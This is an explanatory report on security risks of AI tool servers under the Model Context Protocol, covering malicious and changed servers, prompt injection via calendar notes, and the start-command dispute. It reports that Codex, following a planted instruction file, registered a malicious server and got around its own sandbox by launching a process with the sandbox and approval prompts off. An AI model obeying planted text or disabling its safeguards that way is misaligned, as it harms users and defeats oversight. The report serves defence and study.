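# Security risks of connecting AI models to third-party tool servers through the Model Context Protocol

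## How AI applications connect to tool servers and who is trusted with what

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets AI applications use outside programs, called servers, which supply tools and data. A chat program or coding assistant can use it to look up a calendar, search a company's files, query a database or send an email, if someone has written a server that offers that function. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the protocol in November 2024. ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and other widely used AI products have since adopted it.

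A tool server may run on the user's own computer or hold a credential for the user's accounts, and its author may be a stranger. Any text it returns goes to a language model, which may act on it. The damage a bad server can do depends on which of these powers it has and how closely the AI application checks their use.

### One protocol in place of many connectors

A language model by itself only produces text. For a model to read a calendar, a developer has to write code that turns the model's output into a request to the calendar service and returns the answer to the model. Before MCP, developers wrote much of that code separately for each pair of application and service. OpenAI's 2023 plug-in system reduced this work for ChatGPT, but its connectors were specific to one vendor. Connecting ten applications to twenty services takes up to 200 connectors if each pair has its own, but thirty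 pieces of software if all of them implement one protocol.

*Introducing the Model Context Protocol* announced the protocol on 25 November 2024. David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers had created it at Anthropic, which also released ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and other systems. At first, users connected the Claude Desktop app to servers running on their own machines. Anthropic promised to release tools for running servers remotely later.

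On 9 December 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the non-profit Linux Foundation. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block co-founded the fund. The transfer did not change how the protocol is governed, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025).

The current version of the specification, the fifth, is dated 28 July 2026. It makes the protocol stateless, so each request carries everything a server needs to process it, and it tightens the rules for signing in to remote servers. A post of 11 November on the project's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026) schedules two releases a year, with the next due on 30 March 2027.

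Figures on adoption come from Anthropic and the MCP project, and they do not all measure the same thing. In December 2025 Anthropic reported more than 10,000 active public servers and over 97 million monthly downloads of the Python and TypeScript software development kits, the libraries programmers use to build servers and clients. Model Context Protocol (2026), the announcement of the July revision, puts monthly downloads at close to half a billion, but it counts kits for four programming languages. On the same day, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported over 400 million, a fourfold increase within the year. None of these figures counts users, and automated build systems download the same kit repeatedly.

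Anthropic's directory of servers for Claude grew from over 75 entries in December 2025 to over 950 in July 2026. If the number of public servers has not fallen since December, about nine in ten are still not listed in the directory.

### A calendar lookup, step by step

The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* identifies three parties in every exchange. The host is the AI application the user runs, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. It holds the conversation and manages all connections. Each client runs inside the host and handles the connection to one server, so a host has at least one client per server. The server is the program that offers tools or data.

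A local server runs on the user's machine, where the host usually starts it. A remote server is run by someone else, and the host connects to it over the network. In the documentation's examples, Claude Desktop launches a local file server, and the error-monitoring service Sentry runs a remote server on its own platform.

Suppose that a user has set up a calendar server and asks the assistant whether Thursday afternoon is free.

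1. The host connects. It creates a client for the calendar server, and the client may first send a request to discover what the server supports.
2. The server lists its tools. For each tool it returns a name, a tool description and a schema of the inputs it expects. The tool description is the text with which a server tells the model what a tool does and how to call it. Here it might state that the tool returns all events between two times.
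3. The descriptions enter the model's context, meaning the whole body of text that the model has before it when it produces its next output. The host combines the tools of all connected servers into a single registry for this purpose.
4. The model proposes a call. It has no connection to the server, so it can only output a structured request: the name of the tool, with noon and six o'clock on Thursday as the arguments.
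5. The host intercepts the proposal, finds the client that belongs to the tool and sends the call to the server. It may ask the user first.
6. The server looks up the events and returns them. The host adds the result to the conversation, and the model reads it and answers that the user is free until four.

Text from the server reaches the model twice in this sequence, first as a description and then as a result. The description often arrives before the user has asked anything about calendars, and it can remain in the context while the user talks about other things, although a host with many servers can load descriptions only as it needs them. The description can also change. When a server notifies the client that its tools have changed, the host typically fetches the new list, even in the middle of a conversation.

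The event titles and notes in the calendar server's result come from the user's colleagues, or anyone else who sent an invitation, rather than from the server itself.

Besides tools, servers can supply resources and prompts. Resources are documents or records that the application fetches and may pass to the model. Prompts are templates that the user picks from a menu, and their content can also enter the model's context.

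A language model receives instructions and information as a single sequence of text, which can include the user's question, a tool description and meeting notes. Models do not always tell instructions and information apart. Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. Training makes models more resistant to it but does not eliminate the problem.

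### Inherited permissions and delegated access

Some of what a server can do requires no mistake by the model at all. It depends on the rights the server itself has.

A local server runs under the same user account as the host, so the operating system gives it that account's permissions. In the project's setup guide for Claude Desktop, the user lists two folders, Desktop and Downloads, in a settings file, and Claude Desktop passes their names to a file server as arguments when starting it. A trustworthy server accesses only those folders. But the Model Context Protocol maintainers warn that the server "runs with your user account permissions" and can therefore perform any file operation the user could perform by hand. The operating system does not enforce the folder list, so unless something else confines the process, the server can also open the rest of the user's files.

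Claude Desktop asks for approval before each file operation the model proposes. This protects against bad tool calls but not against bad code in the server, which can open a file without a tool call and so without triggering the approval dialog. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* therefore recommends that hosts start local servers in a sandbox, which uses the operating system to limit the files, networks and programs a process can reach. It lists bugs in legitimate servers, as well as attackers, as possible causes of data loss, so a sandbox is useful even when the server's author is honest.

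A remote server runs on someone else's computer and gets no automatic access to the user's. Its access comes from delegated access, the rights a server has in an outside account because the user gave it an access token. An access token is a digital credential that lets whoever holds it act in an account within stated limits, called its scope. If the calendar server in the example were remote, the user would sign in with the calendar provider on first use and agree to let the server read events. The provider would issue a token with that scope, so the server could read the calendar but could not delete a meeting or open the user's mailbox.

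A scope limits the kind of action a token allows but does little to limit when or for what task it is used. A user may ask about only one Thursday, but the token works for the whole calendar, at any hour, until it expires or someone revokes it. The Model Context Protocol maintainers explain in their security guide that tokens become broader than necessary when a server advertises every scope it has and the client requests them all. A thief with such a token can reach data unrelated to the original task, and revoking it interrupts every other task that relied on it. The maintainers advise starting with low-risk read permissions and requesting more only when an operation needs them.

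Delegation also increases the number of parties involved. According to Anthropic's documentation, in the Team and Enterprise versions of Claude, an owner adds a remote server once for the whole organisation and each member then connects with a personal account. One server may therefore have rights in hundreds of accounts. Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that these relationships can cross several systems and organisational boundaries.

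A local server can have both the user's rights on the machine and a credential for an outside service. For example, the setup guide for Claude Desktop shows a local server for the Brave search engine with a key for Brave's service in its settings.

### The trust model in the specification

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes the division into hosts, clients and servers as a way to keep security boundaries clear. The host is almost entirely responsible for these boundaries. It controls which servers may connect, handles the user's authorisation decisions, enforces consent and security policy, and assembles the text sent to the model.

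Servers, by contrast, "should not be able to read the whole conversation", according to the Model Context Protocol maintainers, and should not see into one another. The host keeps the full history and gives each server only the context it needs, and any interaction between servers passes through the host. In the calendar lookup, the server receives two times on a Thursday, but not the fact that the user wants the afternoon for a hospital appointment, unless the model includes that in the arguments.

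The first design principle in the same list is that servers should be extremely easy to build, and that hosts should take on the complicated work. This probably helped the protocol spread, but it also means that the specification places the fewest requirements on server providers, the party users are likely to know least about.

MCP's security principles require that users understand and agree to all data access and operations. Hosts must obtain consent before they expose a user's data to a server or invoke any tool. Implementers should treat descriptions of a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. However, the Model Context Protocol maintainers write in a draft of the July 2026 revision that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level", and the previous revision contains the same statement.

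A protocol defines the form of messages. Those messages don't show a server whether the host displayed a dialog to the user, or show a host what the server will do with the data it has just received.

The wording of the principles is also weaker than it looks. Under the specification's convention, MUST and SHOULD carry their defined force only in capitals. The principles on consent use a lower-case "must", and the guidelines that follow them use SHOULD. Model Context Protocol (2026), the chapter on tools in the July revision, likewise says that a human SHOULD always be able to deny a tool call, and it leaves the design of the interface to developers. The Model Context Protocol maintainers' guide to servers lists advance approval of certain safe operations as one possible form of user control. A host that asks about the calendar tool only once may therefore well be within the rules. The binding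 requirements mostly concern narrower matters, such as signing in and installing servers.

That guide also describes a travel server that asks the user to confirm a booking. The server sends this request, and a malicious developer can leave it out of their server, so it does not count as a security check by the host.

SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* says the July revision shifts critical security duties from the protocol to developers and platform operators. Host developers were already responsible for consent and server isolation, so there was little to shift in those areas. The revision also deprecates sampling, a feature that lets a server request text from the host's model, although sampling will keep working for at least twelve months.

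### Separate connections, one context

Separate clients isolate the servers' connections from each other. A calendar server cannot send a message to an email server through its client or read the email server's replies. The protocol does not cover what happens in the model's context. The Model Context Protocol maintainers limit it to the exchange of context and leave each application to decide how to use models and manage the text those models receive.

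A harmless example in the project's guide to servers shows why this gap matters. A travel planner connects to three servers, one for travel, one for weather, and one for calendar and email. The host offers the model the tools of all three, so a prompt template from the travel server can lead the model to call a tool on the weather server, as the Model Context Protocol maintainers note. The model then books flights and a hotel, enters the trip in the calendar, and sends a confirmation by email.

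The maintainers present this as the main attraction of connecting several servers, but it also provides a way around the separation between them. The travel server has no connection to the email server and no rights in the user's mailbox, yet its text helped cause an email to be sent. The maintainers do not mention this risk, but it follows from their example because a hostile template would take the same route.

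Information can also leak this way. Once the user's calendar entries are in the context, the model may include some of them in the arguments of a call to the travel server, which then holds data it had no right to request. The rule that servers receive only the context they need therefore depends on what the model writes into each call and whether anything checks the call before it is sent.

The host is well placed to make that check because every call passes through it. It usually does this with a dialog, which shows the user the proposed action but not necessarily the text that led the model to propose it. For example, an email about a trip looks reasonable to a user who is planning one. The alternative is host-side policy enforcement, in which the host or its operating system applies rules to servers and tool calls regardless of what the model or server requests.

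### Malicious servers, compromised servers and hostile text

A private calendar entry can reach a stranger in several ways, and the remedies differ.

The server may be malicious, meaning that its author built it to copy entries or later changed it to do so. The author controls the code, the tool descriptions and the results, and so doesn't need to deceive the model. If the server is local, its code runs with the user's permissions on the machine from the moment it starts. A user or a company can guard against this by checking who published the server and reading its code, but a check made at installation covers only the version checked.

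Checks on the publisher are of little use when an intruder compromises an honest server, either by breaking into its operator's systems or by gaining control of how it is published. The server's name, address and publisher's reputation are all still genuine. The intruder gets whatever the server already had, which for a remote server may include the access tokens of all its users. Those users' own machines may show no sign of trouble. The size of the loss depends considerably on earlier decisions about how much access the tokens gave, how long they stayed valid, and how many of them the operator kept.

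A legitimate server can also return hostile text while working as intended. Anyone who can send the user a calendar invitation can write text in its notes, which the calendar server is designed to return. If the notes contain a prompt injection and the model follows it, the model may call another tool that the user is authorized to use, such as email. The attacker needs no access token and no code on the user's machine. Success depends on how the model responds and which other tools the host has connected. Auditing the calendar server again would not reveal a fault, because the server has none. A host rule that blocks email to unknown addresses could still prevent the model from emailing the user's data to the attacker.

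## Fake tool servers on GitHub and the permissions a local server inherits

A malicious local server can do harm as soon as the host starts it, whereas hostile text has no effect unless a model follows it. On 26 November 2026 the application-security company Apiiro described two such servers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They posed as helpers for Lighter and Aster, two crypto exchanges whose traders earn points towards token giveaways, and offered to check a wallet's trading volume, points and eligibility. On Windows they installed a credential stealer, which copies passwords and other secrets, and a clipboard hijacker, which replaces what the user has copied.

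To install either server, a user had to find it on GitHub, copy its code to their own machine and connect an AI application such as Claude, Cursor or Cline to it, according to The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026).

### What the crypto servers installed

In Apiiro's test on an isolated Windows machine, the server first installed the software libraries it needed, as many legitimate servers do. About 18 seconds in, it downloaded an encrypted program and loaded it into memory. It then saved the clipboard hijacker to disk, disguised as a component of Microsoft's Edge browser, and launched it. On a later start, the server reached the same point in about 7 seconds.

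The stealer's internal name is Beretta, a name Apiiro found in no earlier report. Public threat feeds had mislabeled it as StealC, a stealer that criminals can buy, but the two use different cryptography and configuration formats. ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026) lists about 200 target applications, including browsers, crypto wallets, the password manager KeePass and the messaging services Telegram and Discord.

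People usually copy and paste crypto addresses because they are long, and the clipboard hijacker replaces a copied address with one of 23 built into it. Those addresses had received about $49,900 at 16 November prices, excluding transfers between the attackers' own wallets. Apiiro did not measure victims' losses or publish a victim count. Someone also emptied three other wallets within three minutes of their receiving just enough to cover transaction fees, which Apiiro reads as a sign that the attackers held the keys to those wallets.

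The two servers were part of a larger operation that Apiiro calls MIOU. It had 36 live repositories (published code projects) at the time of the report, and the other 34 offered things like trading bots, wallet tools and apps that show a fake balance. So the servers probably account for only some of the $49,900.

Oliver Zehentleitner documented an earlier wave of the campaign. ThreatRoundup dates the operation to April at the latest, and the first payments arrived in February 2026, which suggests that it began before April. GitHub had removed 17 repositories by 26 November, but the operators were still adding new ones on 28 November.

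The popularity of these projects was misleading. Apiiro examined 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or posted on the repositories, and 1,222 of them appeared to have been created in a batch. A bot had written all but 104 of the 26,511 recorded code changes, which made the projects look well maintained. One of the operation's repositories came first in 18 of 54 GitHub searches that a developer might run.

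Earlier in 2026, the AI-security company Straiker found a malicious copy of an MCP server for the Oura Ring, a health tracker. The copy delivered credential-stealing malware, and its makers used fake GitHub accounts to promote it and got it into legitimate MCP registries. Island's *AgentBaiting* describes a much larger campaign of about 7,600 malicious repositories. More than 800 of them posed as MCP servers or as skills, which are add-ons that give an agent a new ability. This part of the campaign peaked in April 2026. Island measured over 14 million downloads across the whole campaign, but downloads don't necessarily mean infections, and the AI-themed repositories were only about a tenth of the total.

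The crypto servers ran their harmful code straight from the copied repository, so it bypassed the scanners that check registry packages. Earlier fakes, such as the Oura copy, came as registry packages or with a separate launcher.

### Why approving tool calls could not help

In the calendar lookup described earlier, the host may ask the user to approve the model's proposed call before sending it. By then the server has been running since the host connected to it in the first step. In the crypto servers, extra code attached to the main function started a hidden task at launch, and in Apiiro's test the malware was running before the agent's first tool call.

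In this attack, the host (Claude, Cursor or Cline) started a program that its user had told it to start. The attack did not exploit a flaw in any of these hosts, and refusing every tool call would not have protected the user. A model with perfect resistance to prompt injection would not have helped either, because the attack contained no planted instruction for a model to follow.

The user's only important decision here was to add the server to the host's settings, and they made it without seeing a list of the files or accounts the server would open.

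### What a local server inherits

Desktop operating systems mostly control access by user account rather than by program. To start a local server, the host reads a command from its settings, which specifies the program and its arguments, and asks the operating system to run it. The operating system creates a process, which is a running copy of the program, under the same user account as the host. When the process tries to open a file, the operating system checks whether that account may open it, but not whether a calendar server, for example, needs to read the user's tax returns.

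Besides the user's files, the server can by default reach any internet address and other machines on the home or office network. It can also start other programs, including ones that keep running after the host closes.

A local server can also reach many of the user's stored credentials. Browsers save small files that keep a person signed in to websites, and developers often keep keys for cloud services in ordinary settings files. Encryption only partly protects these credentials, because the user's own programs must be able to decrypt them and the server runs as one of those programs.

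This weakens the distinction between inherited permissions and delegated access. The user never gave the crypto servers a token for any outside account, but a server that can read other programs' tokens and session files can take over access that the user delegated to those programs for purposes unrelated to MCP. The token's scope still applies, but someone chose it for a different program.

Inheriting the user's permissions does not by itself give a local server administrator rights or access to the files of other people who use the same computer. Some operating systems add further checks. macOS, for instance, asks the user before an application first opens the Documents or Downloads folder. Mobile phones go further and isolate each app by default, so people who are used to phones may expect more separation between programs than a desktop computer provides.

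MCP's messages do not add a barrier between the host and a local server. The two exchange messages through standard input and output (stdio), the text channels that an operating system gives every program. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) describes a server using stdio as staying within the same trust boundary as the host. Programs inside one trust boundary have no defences against each other, which is reasonable if the user wrote all of them but much less so if some came from a search on GitHub.

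The command that starts a local server is usually stored in a plain file. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) describes NextChat, a chat application that reads a configuration file listing its servers and the command and arguments for each. Another application in the study reads and writes such a file in its own data folder. Anyone who can change such a file can choose a program that the host will run with the user's permissions.

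### How much of this access ordinary servers use

Legitimate servers need much of the access they inherit. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (2025) analysed the code of 2,562 servers and sorted their privileged operations into four groups. File operations include reading a project's documents and writing output. Network operations fetch remote data or send notifications. System operations start other programs, change environment settings or read the machine's configuration. Memory operations inspect memory or share it with other processes.

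Network operations appeared in 1,438 of the servers (56 percent) and system operations in 1,237 (48 percent). File and memory operations were less common. Less popular servers often contained a disproportionate share of the high-risk operations, which is a concern because few people are likely to have read their code.

These counts come from an automated reading of the code. They show that a server contains an operation, but not that the server ever carries it out, let alone with bad intent. Most of the operations have an obvious legitimate use. For example, a server that runs a programmer's tests has to start other programs, and one that reports the weather has to use the network.

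Local servers are hard for host developers to restrict. Denying them all network access would break something in more than half of the servers in the study, but if the host allowed everything, a weather server could copy the user's browser data. Anything in between requires someone to choose a separate set of permissions for each server.

Estimates of how many servers are malicious are much weaker. VirusTotal's *What 17,845 GitHub Repos Taught Us About Malicious MCP Servers* (2025) describes a preliminary audit in which an automated code-analysis tool flagged roughly 1,400 repositories, nearly 8 percent, as potentially malicious. The flagged repositories need closer review because careless code can look like hostile code, and VirusTotal warned that well-meaning authors also publish code with critical vulnerabilities.

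Newer measurements mostly concern the risk from strangers who reach a server from outside. *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested internet-facing servers, and *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* examined how remote servers check who is connecting. The 2025 study remains the better guide to what a local server can do to the person who installed it.

### The dispute over the start command

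In April 2026 the security company OX Security argued in *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* that the way MCP software starts local servers is a design flaw, which it called "a critical, systemic vulnerability at the core of the Model Context Protocol". It was criticizing the official software development kits, which include a function that takes a start command and runs it.

The function runs whatever command it receives. It can't confirm beforehand that the command starts an MCP server, because the only way to find out is to run the program and see whether it responds correctly. A user who writes the command gains no new access, since they could have run the same program without MCP. But if an outsider can write or change the command, they can run any program with the permissions of the account the host runs under.

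ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* reports that the researchers were reviewing possible attacks on AI software when they first found a vulnerability in GPT Researcher, an open-source research assistant, in a feature for configuring a custom local server. Such a feature is harmless when one person runs the program on a laptop. But when a company offers the program as a public web service, a stranger can fill in the settings, and the resulting command runs on the company's machine with access to its databases and keys.

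OX Security then found variants of the problem in other products. Its statement lists ten, nine rated critical in severity and one, Upsonic, rated high.

| Who could influence the start command | Products | Status in OX Security's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who could reach the web interface, without signing in | Agent Zero, Fay Framework, Langchain-Chatchat, Jaaz | Reported to the developers |
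| Someone using the application's interface | GPT Researcher | Reported to the developers |
| A signed-in user | LiteLLM, Bisheng (where anyone could register) | Patched |
| Someone who could choose the arguments of a permitted program | Upsonic | Warning |
| The author of text that the model reads | Windsurf | Reported to the developers |
| Someone able to intercept and alter network traffic | DocsGPT | Patched |

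Most of these products trusted whoever was using a settings page. The risk in Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, is closer to what an ordinary MCP user faces. Text from an untrusted source could lead Windsurf's model to cause a program to start on the user's own machine, with no action by the user. OX Security also counts Cursor, Visual Studio Code, Claude Code and Gemini CLI as vulnerable, but attacks on those products required some user interaction.

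The company put the reach of the problem at more than 150 million downloads, over 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. As with the adoption figures, downloads are not a count of users, and a download exposes someone only if the resulting product lets an outsider influence the start command. An accessible server is not necessarily exploitable, and 200,000 is an upper limit. The firmest evidence is that the researchers ran commands on six live services and made over 30 disclosures to developers.

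Anthropic declined to change the protocol. According to OX Security, it called the behaviour "expected", described the stdio model as a secure default and said that developers are responsible for checking and cleaning any outside input before using it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability* also reports the refusal and the word "expected". Anthropic did not object when the researchers said they would publish.

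Anthropic has a good case. Every widely used programming language has a function for starting programs, and when a careless web service passes a stranger's text to it, programmers normally blame the service, not the function. Abderrahmane Smimite, whose team audited its own MCP server in response to the advisory, takes a similar view of the headline in *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory*. Smimite calls the report well worth reading but considers the technical finding narrower than a casual reader might assume.

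OX Security's best argument is that the same mistake appeared in many products. If many teams independently misuse a function, a safer default in the official kits would protect more people than warning each team, because it would reach every product built on the kits. The company proposes that the kits either run only commands listed in advance in a file called a manifest or check each command against an allowlist.

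The company's own findings cast doubt on the allowlist. Upsonic already had one, and the researchers got around it through the arguments of a permitted program, a package runner. A package runner fetches and runs whatever package its arguments name, so permitting it allows almost anything to run. The researchers also report getting past the protections in Flowise, another AI framework. An allowlist would have to cover complete commands, including their arguments, which would make it close to a manifest.

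A manifest would help against strangers with access to a settings page, as long as they could not also edit the manifest. It would not have stopped the crypto servers, because the user entered the start command deliberately and the harmful code was in the server it started.

The sanitisation that Anthropic recommends suits web forms, where a developer can refuse any outside input that reaches the start command. It is less suited to Windsurf, where a model can write the start command after reading hostile text. That command may be well formed, in which case sanitising it would change nothing. The host would need to trace what led the model to write the command, or else prevent the model from adding servers.

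Calling the problem "systemic" overstates it, because each of the ten flaws also required a product to let an untrusted party influence the start command. But calling the behavior "expected" is a weak response to such a common mistake. The kits could make the mistake less likely while still supporting local servers, even if the proposed fixes would solve only part of the problem.

### What the specification asks of hosts

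Under the security guide that accompanies the MCP specification, a host that lets users add a local server with one click MUST obtain their consent before it runs anything. The host has to show the exact, complete start command, including all arguments, make clear that it will run code on the user's system, and let the user cancel.

The guide's further advice is worded as SHOULD, so it is recommended but not required. Hosts should highlight commands that look dangerous, warn about access to sensitive locations, and remind users that a local server has the same privileges as the host. They should also run the server in a sandbox with minimal privileges by default and let the user grant more where the server needs them.

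The binding part would have done little against the crypto servers. Users added them by editing the host's settings, as the project's instructions directed, so the rule on one-click installation may not have applied. If a dialog had appeared, it would probably have shown a start command much like that of any honest server written in the same language. An expert can tell from the exact command which program will run, but not what the program contains.

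A sandbox would have done more by limiting the server to its own folder and a connection to one exchange, which is all it needs to check trading points. Without access to browser profiles and wallets, the stealer would have had little to steal. An allowlist of network destinations could have stopped the malware from being downloaded, but only if it named the exchange specifically. The malware came through Cloudflare, which also carries a large share of ordinary web traffic, and a rule that allowed all of Cloudflare would have let it through. The clipboard needs its own restriction, since limits on file and network access do not stop a program from replacing a copied address.

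Both sides of the April dispute agree on this remedy. OX Security also advises running MCP services in a sandbox and denying full disk access to servers that don't need it. The two sides disagree about who has to act. As long as sandboxing is a recommendation, each host developer decides whether to provide a sandbox, and a host without one can still follow the specification.

### Servers that the user did not choose

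Consent at installation depends on a person installing the server. Coding agents can edit files and run commands, and on many machines they can edit the file that lists the MCP servers.

On 22 October 2026 Forever Security, a company that sells monitoring for AI agents, reported in *Markdown Is the New Executable* that it had stopped a coding agent on a customer's machine from installing a known malicious package. Someone had started the agent in the Downloads folder, and it was following an instruction file there. Such files normally hold a project's own guidelines, and agents are built to read and obey them. This one looked like routine engineering notes, with the harmful part near the end. The researchers showed that a web page can save such a file to the Downloads folder without a click, but nobody knows whether the customer's file got there that way.

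They then gave the same file to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in an isolated virtual machine. Codex added a new MCP server to its own settings, and that server's start command installed the malicious package. KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) notes that these settings apply to the whole machine, so Codex had to read the file only once for every later session to load the server, whatever folder the user was working in.

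Codex complied in more than 90 percent of attempts, by the company's count. The security engineer David (2026) writes in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* that most of these tests used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator, and that the researchers ran the real package once. This does not much affect the point about the settings, since the tests with both versions measured whether the agent decided to register the server. David could not check the company's claim that about half of its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder.

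The test also showed that Codex could bypass its own sandbox. The sandbox blocked network access, which should have prevented the installation, but Codex started a second process with the sandbox and the approval prompts switched off. According to David, the planted file told Codex to do this, while KIberblick quotes the researchers as saying that the model wrote the setting itself.

Forever Security argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch here, because an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as designed. The reasoning resembles Anthropic's in April and has a similar weakness. It is sensible for an agent to read project guidelines, but that does not mean text in a folder should be enough to register a program that runs at every start. A host could let the agent read the guidelines and still require the user to confirm any change to its list of servers,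 in a step the agent cannot control. Until hosts do so, KIberblick advises users to start agents only in project folders they know, check the settings for servers they did not add, and renew the agent's credentials if they find one.

An agent can also pick a bad server without any attacker's instructions. Island calls it AgentBaiting when an agent searching for a new ability finds one of the fake repositories. Zorz (2026), in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, reports that agents install deprecated servers because they know them from their training data. High-severity flaws in those servers are going unpatched. A person choosing a server might have seen the notice that its developers had abandoned it.

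## The postmark-mcp package: a server that changed after users trusted it

The crypto servers carried malware from the start, so a careful reader of their code could have rejected them. The first versions of postmark-mcp, an email server, would have passed the same check. The developer then added one line that sent a copy of every email to an outside address. Koi Security, which sells protection against malicious packages, discovered the change and called postmark-mcp the first malicious MCP server seen in real use.

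Postmark, an email delivery service, had made the code of its MCP server public on GitHub. A developer with no connection to the company copied that code and published it under the same name on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. Postmark's *Security Alert* states that the company had no part in the package and had not published its MCP server on npm before the incident. Users therefore had no official npm package to compare with the copy.

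According to The Hacker News (2025), the developer uploaded the first version on 15 September 2025 and released version 1.0.16, the first with the extra line, on 17 September. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities and malicious packages, also names 1.0.16 as the version that turned malicious. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* dates Koi's report to 25 September. By then the package was no longer on npm. Koi says it asked the developer for an explanation but never received one, and that the developer deleted the package after the request.

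Koi warns that a tool can be legitimate "for months" before it becomes malicious, but the 15 versions over which Postmark says the attacker built trust came out within two days. Users probably trusted the server more because of Postmark's name, and perhaps the developer's 31 other npm packages, than because of any record of its own.

### Downloads and victims

The only measured figure is 1,643 downloads across all versions, including the harmless ones. Nobody has published how many people ran a malicious version or how many emails it copied.

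Koi's larger numbers are guesses, as the company says. It started from 1,500 downloads a week and assumed that 20 percent were in active use, which gave 300 organisations. At 10 to 50 emails a day each, that would make 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. The calculation counts every active download as a separate organisation, which probably overstates the number of organisations. The package had only 1,643 downloads in total, so it can have had only one week at that rate.

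Removal from npm prevented new installations, but Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* points out that installed copies keep running until someone uninstalls them. Users also had to replace any passwords or keys that had passed through their email.

### What the user had approved

A user who installs a local server approves a name and a start command. That command often calls a package runner, which may fetch a newer release at a later start if the command does not specify an exact version. Someone who added postmark-mcp on 16 September could have been running a different program two days later without changing a setting or seeing a dialog.

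Approving each email separately would not have exposed the theft either. A host can show the user the recipient, subject and text in the model's proposed call, but the server added the hidden recipient after receiving that call. Its reply confirmed only that the email had gone out, so neither the user nor the model had any sign of the copy.

The sandbox that would have hampered the crypto servers is also of little use here. Postmark-mcp needed none of the user's files. It used a token for the user's Postmark account to send email, as the user intended. Postmark's own systems then delivered the attacker's copy, so a rule that let the server contact only Postmark would have allowed the theft. Snyk advised companies to block the attacker's domain at the edge of their networks, but that would not stop a message sent from Postmark's network. The copies did leave a trace in the email logs, which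 Koi, Snyk and Postmark all told users to check.

### Changed programs, descriptions and owners

Security researchers use the term "rug pull" for a harmful change made after approval. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, lists it as a separate category. The term covers changes that are visible in different places.

The postmark-mcp program changed, but its tool description did not. Snyk compared versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.18 and found that the only notable difference was the added recipient. An expert can make that comparison for a local server because both versions are available as files. The operator of a remote server can replace the program at any time, and users have no copy to inspect.

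A changed tool description reaches the model directly and can steer its behavior, even if the program stays the same. Such changes are common in honest servers. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) compared the first and latest versions of servers and found that developers had modified 32.5 percent of the original tools and removed another 22.1 percent.

The list of inputs that a tool accepts can change too. Suppose an email tool gains an optional input for attachments. Old calls still work, so nobody has a reason to check the update, but the model can now send files. *SchemaCaps* (2026) searched for updates like this, which stay compatible with old calls but widen what an agent may do. The most concerning changes appeared in 20 of 228 pairs of successive releases, and all 20 came from six servers. The study was a pilot on the official reference servers and 15 popular packages, and it does not estimate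 how common the problem is overall.

The address of a remote server can also pass to someone else. If the operator lets a domain name expire, a stranger can register it, and host applications that still have the address in their settings will send their requests to the new owner. The operator can also redirect users to a new address. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of registry entries, found that 4.2 percent of the servers with more than one listed version had moved to a different host, and that there was no mechanism to inform installed clients. Most of these moves may be ordinary changes of hosting provider, but a user's host application has no way to verify this.

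### Pinning a version

The simplest defence is to pin the server, which means naming one exact version in the start command. A user who had pinned version 1.0.15 of postmark-mcp would not have received 1.0.16. Pinning would not have helped a new user who pinned the latest version on 18 September. The security firm Bishop Fox recommends a fresh review before each change to the pinned version, since a new release can be unsafe even if all earlier ones were safe.

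Pinning a server to one version may also not stop all of its code from changing, because most servers rely on dozens of other packages, called dependencies, which have their own versions. Zorz (2026), in *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*, reports on a server that the network-security vendor Corelight had pinned to one release on an administrator's workstation. Over five weeks, the server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies, and 23 of its 69 packages changed version, including a cryptography library and the MCP software development kit.

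The package runner caused this by ignoring the project's lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every dependency, and selecting dependencies again whenever it rebuilt the server's environment. In a single week, the MCP servers on that workstation connected to 11 management systems, among them the firewall, over 1,600 times in total. Malicious code in any one dependency would have had the same access.

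Corelight then reviewed 35 servers from two vendor catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation fetched dependencies from a public registry, either each time the server started or each time it was installed or built. The problem was easy to find, but the sample is small and partly Corelight's own, so it can't be used to estimate the share of all servers affected.

Freezing the servers completely did keep their packages from changing. The team installed five servers once from lock files, switched off update checks and started the installed programs directly. The servers started 457 times over the next two weeks, and their package lists matched the original record every time.

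But frozen software misses security fixes. In one of the frozen servers, 40 packages were already older than the versions the runner would have fetched that day, and some of them were security-sensitive. James Lagermann, who led the work, has the servers he maintains checked for vulnerabilities every night and updates any affected server the next morning. A company with security staff can copy that routine, though a person running six servers on a laptop probably won't.

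### Checking a hash of the description

The user of a remote server has no local copy to pin, but the host can at least check whether the tool descriptions the server provides have changed. When the user approves a tool, the host stores a hash of its description, which is a short value computed from the text. The host recomputes the hash each time the server lists its tools and asks for approval again if the hash has changed.

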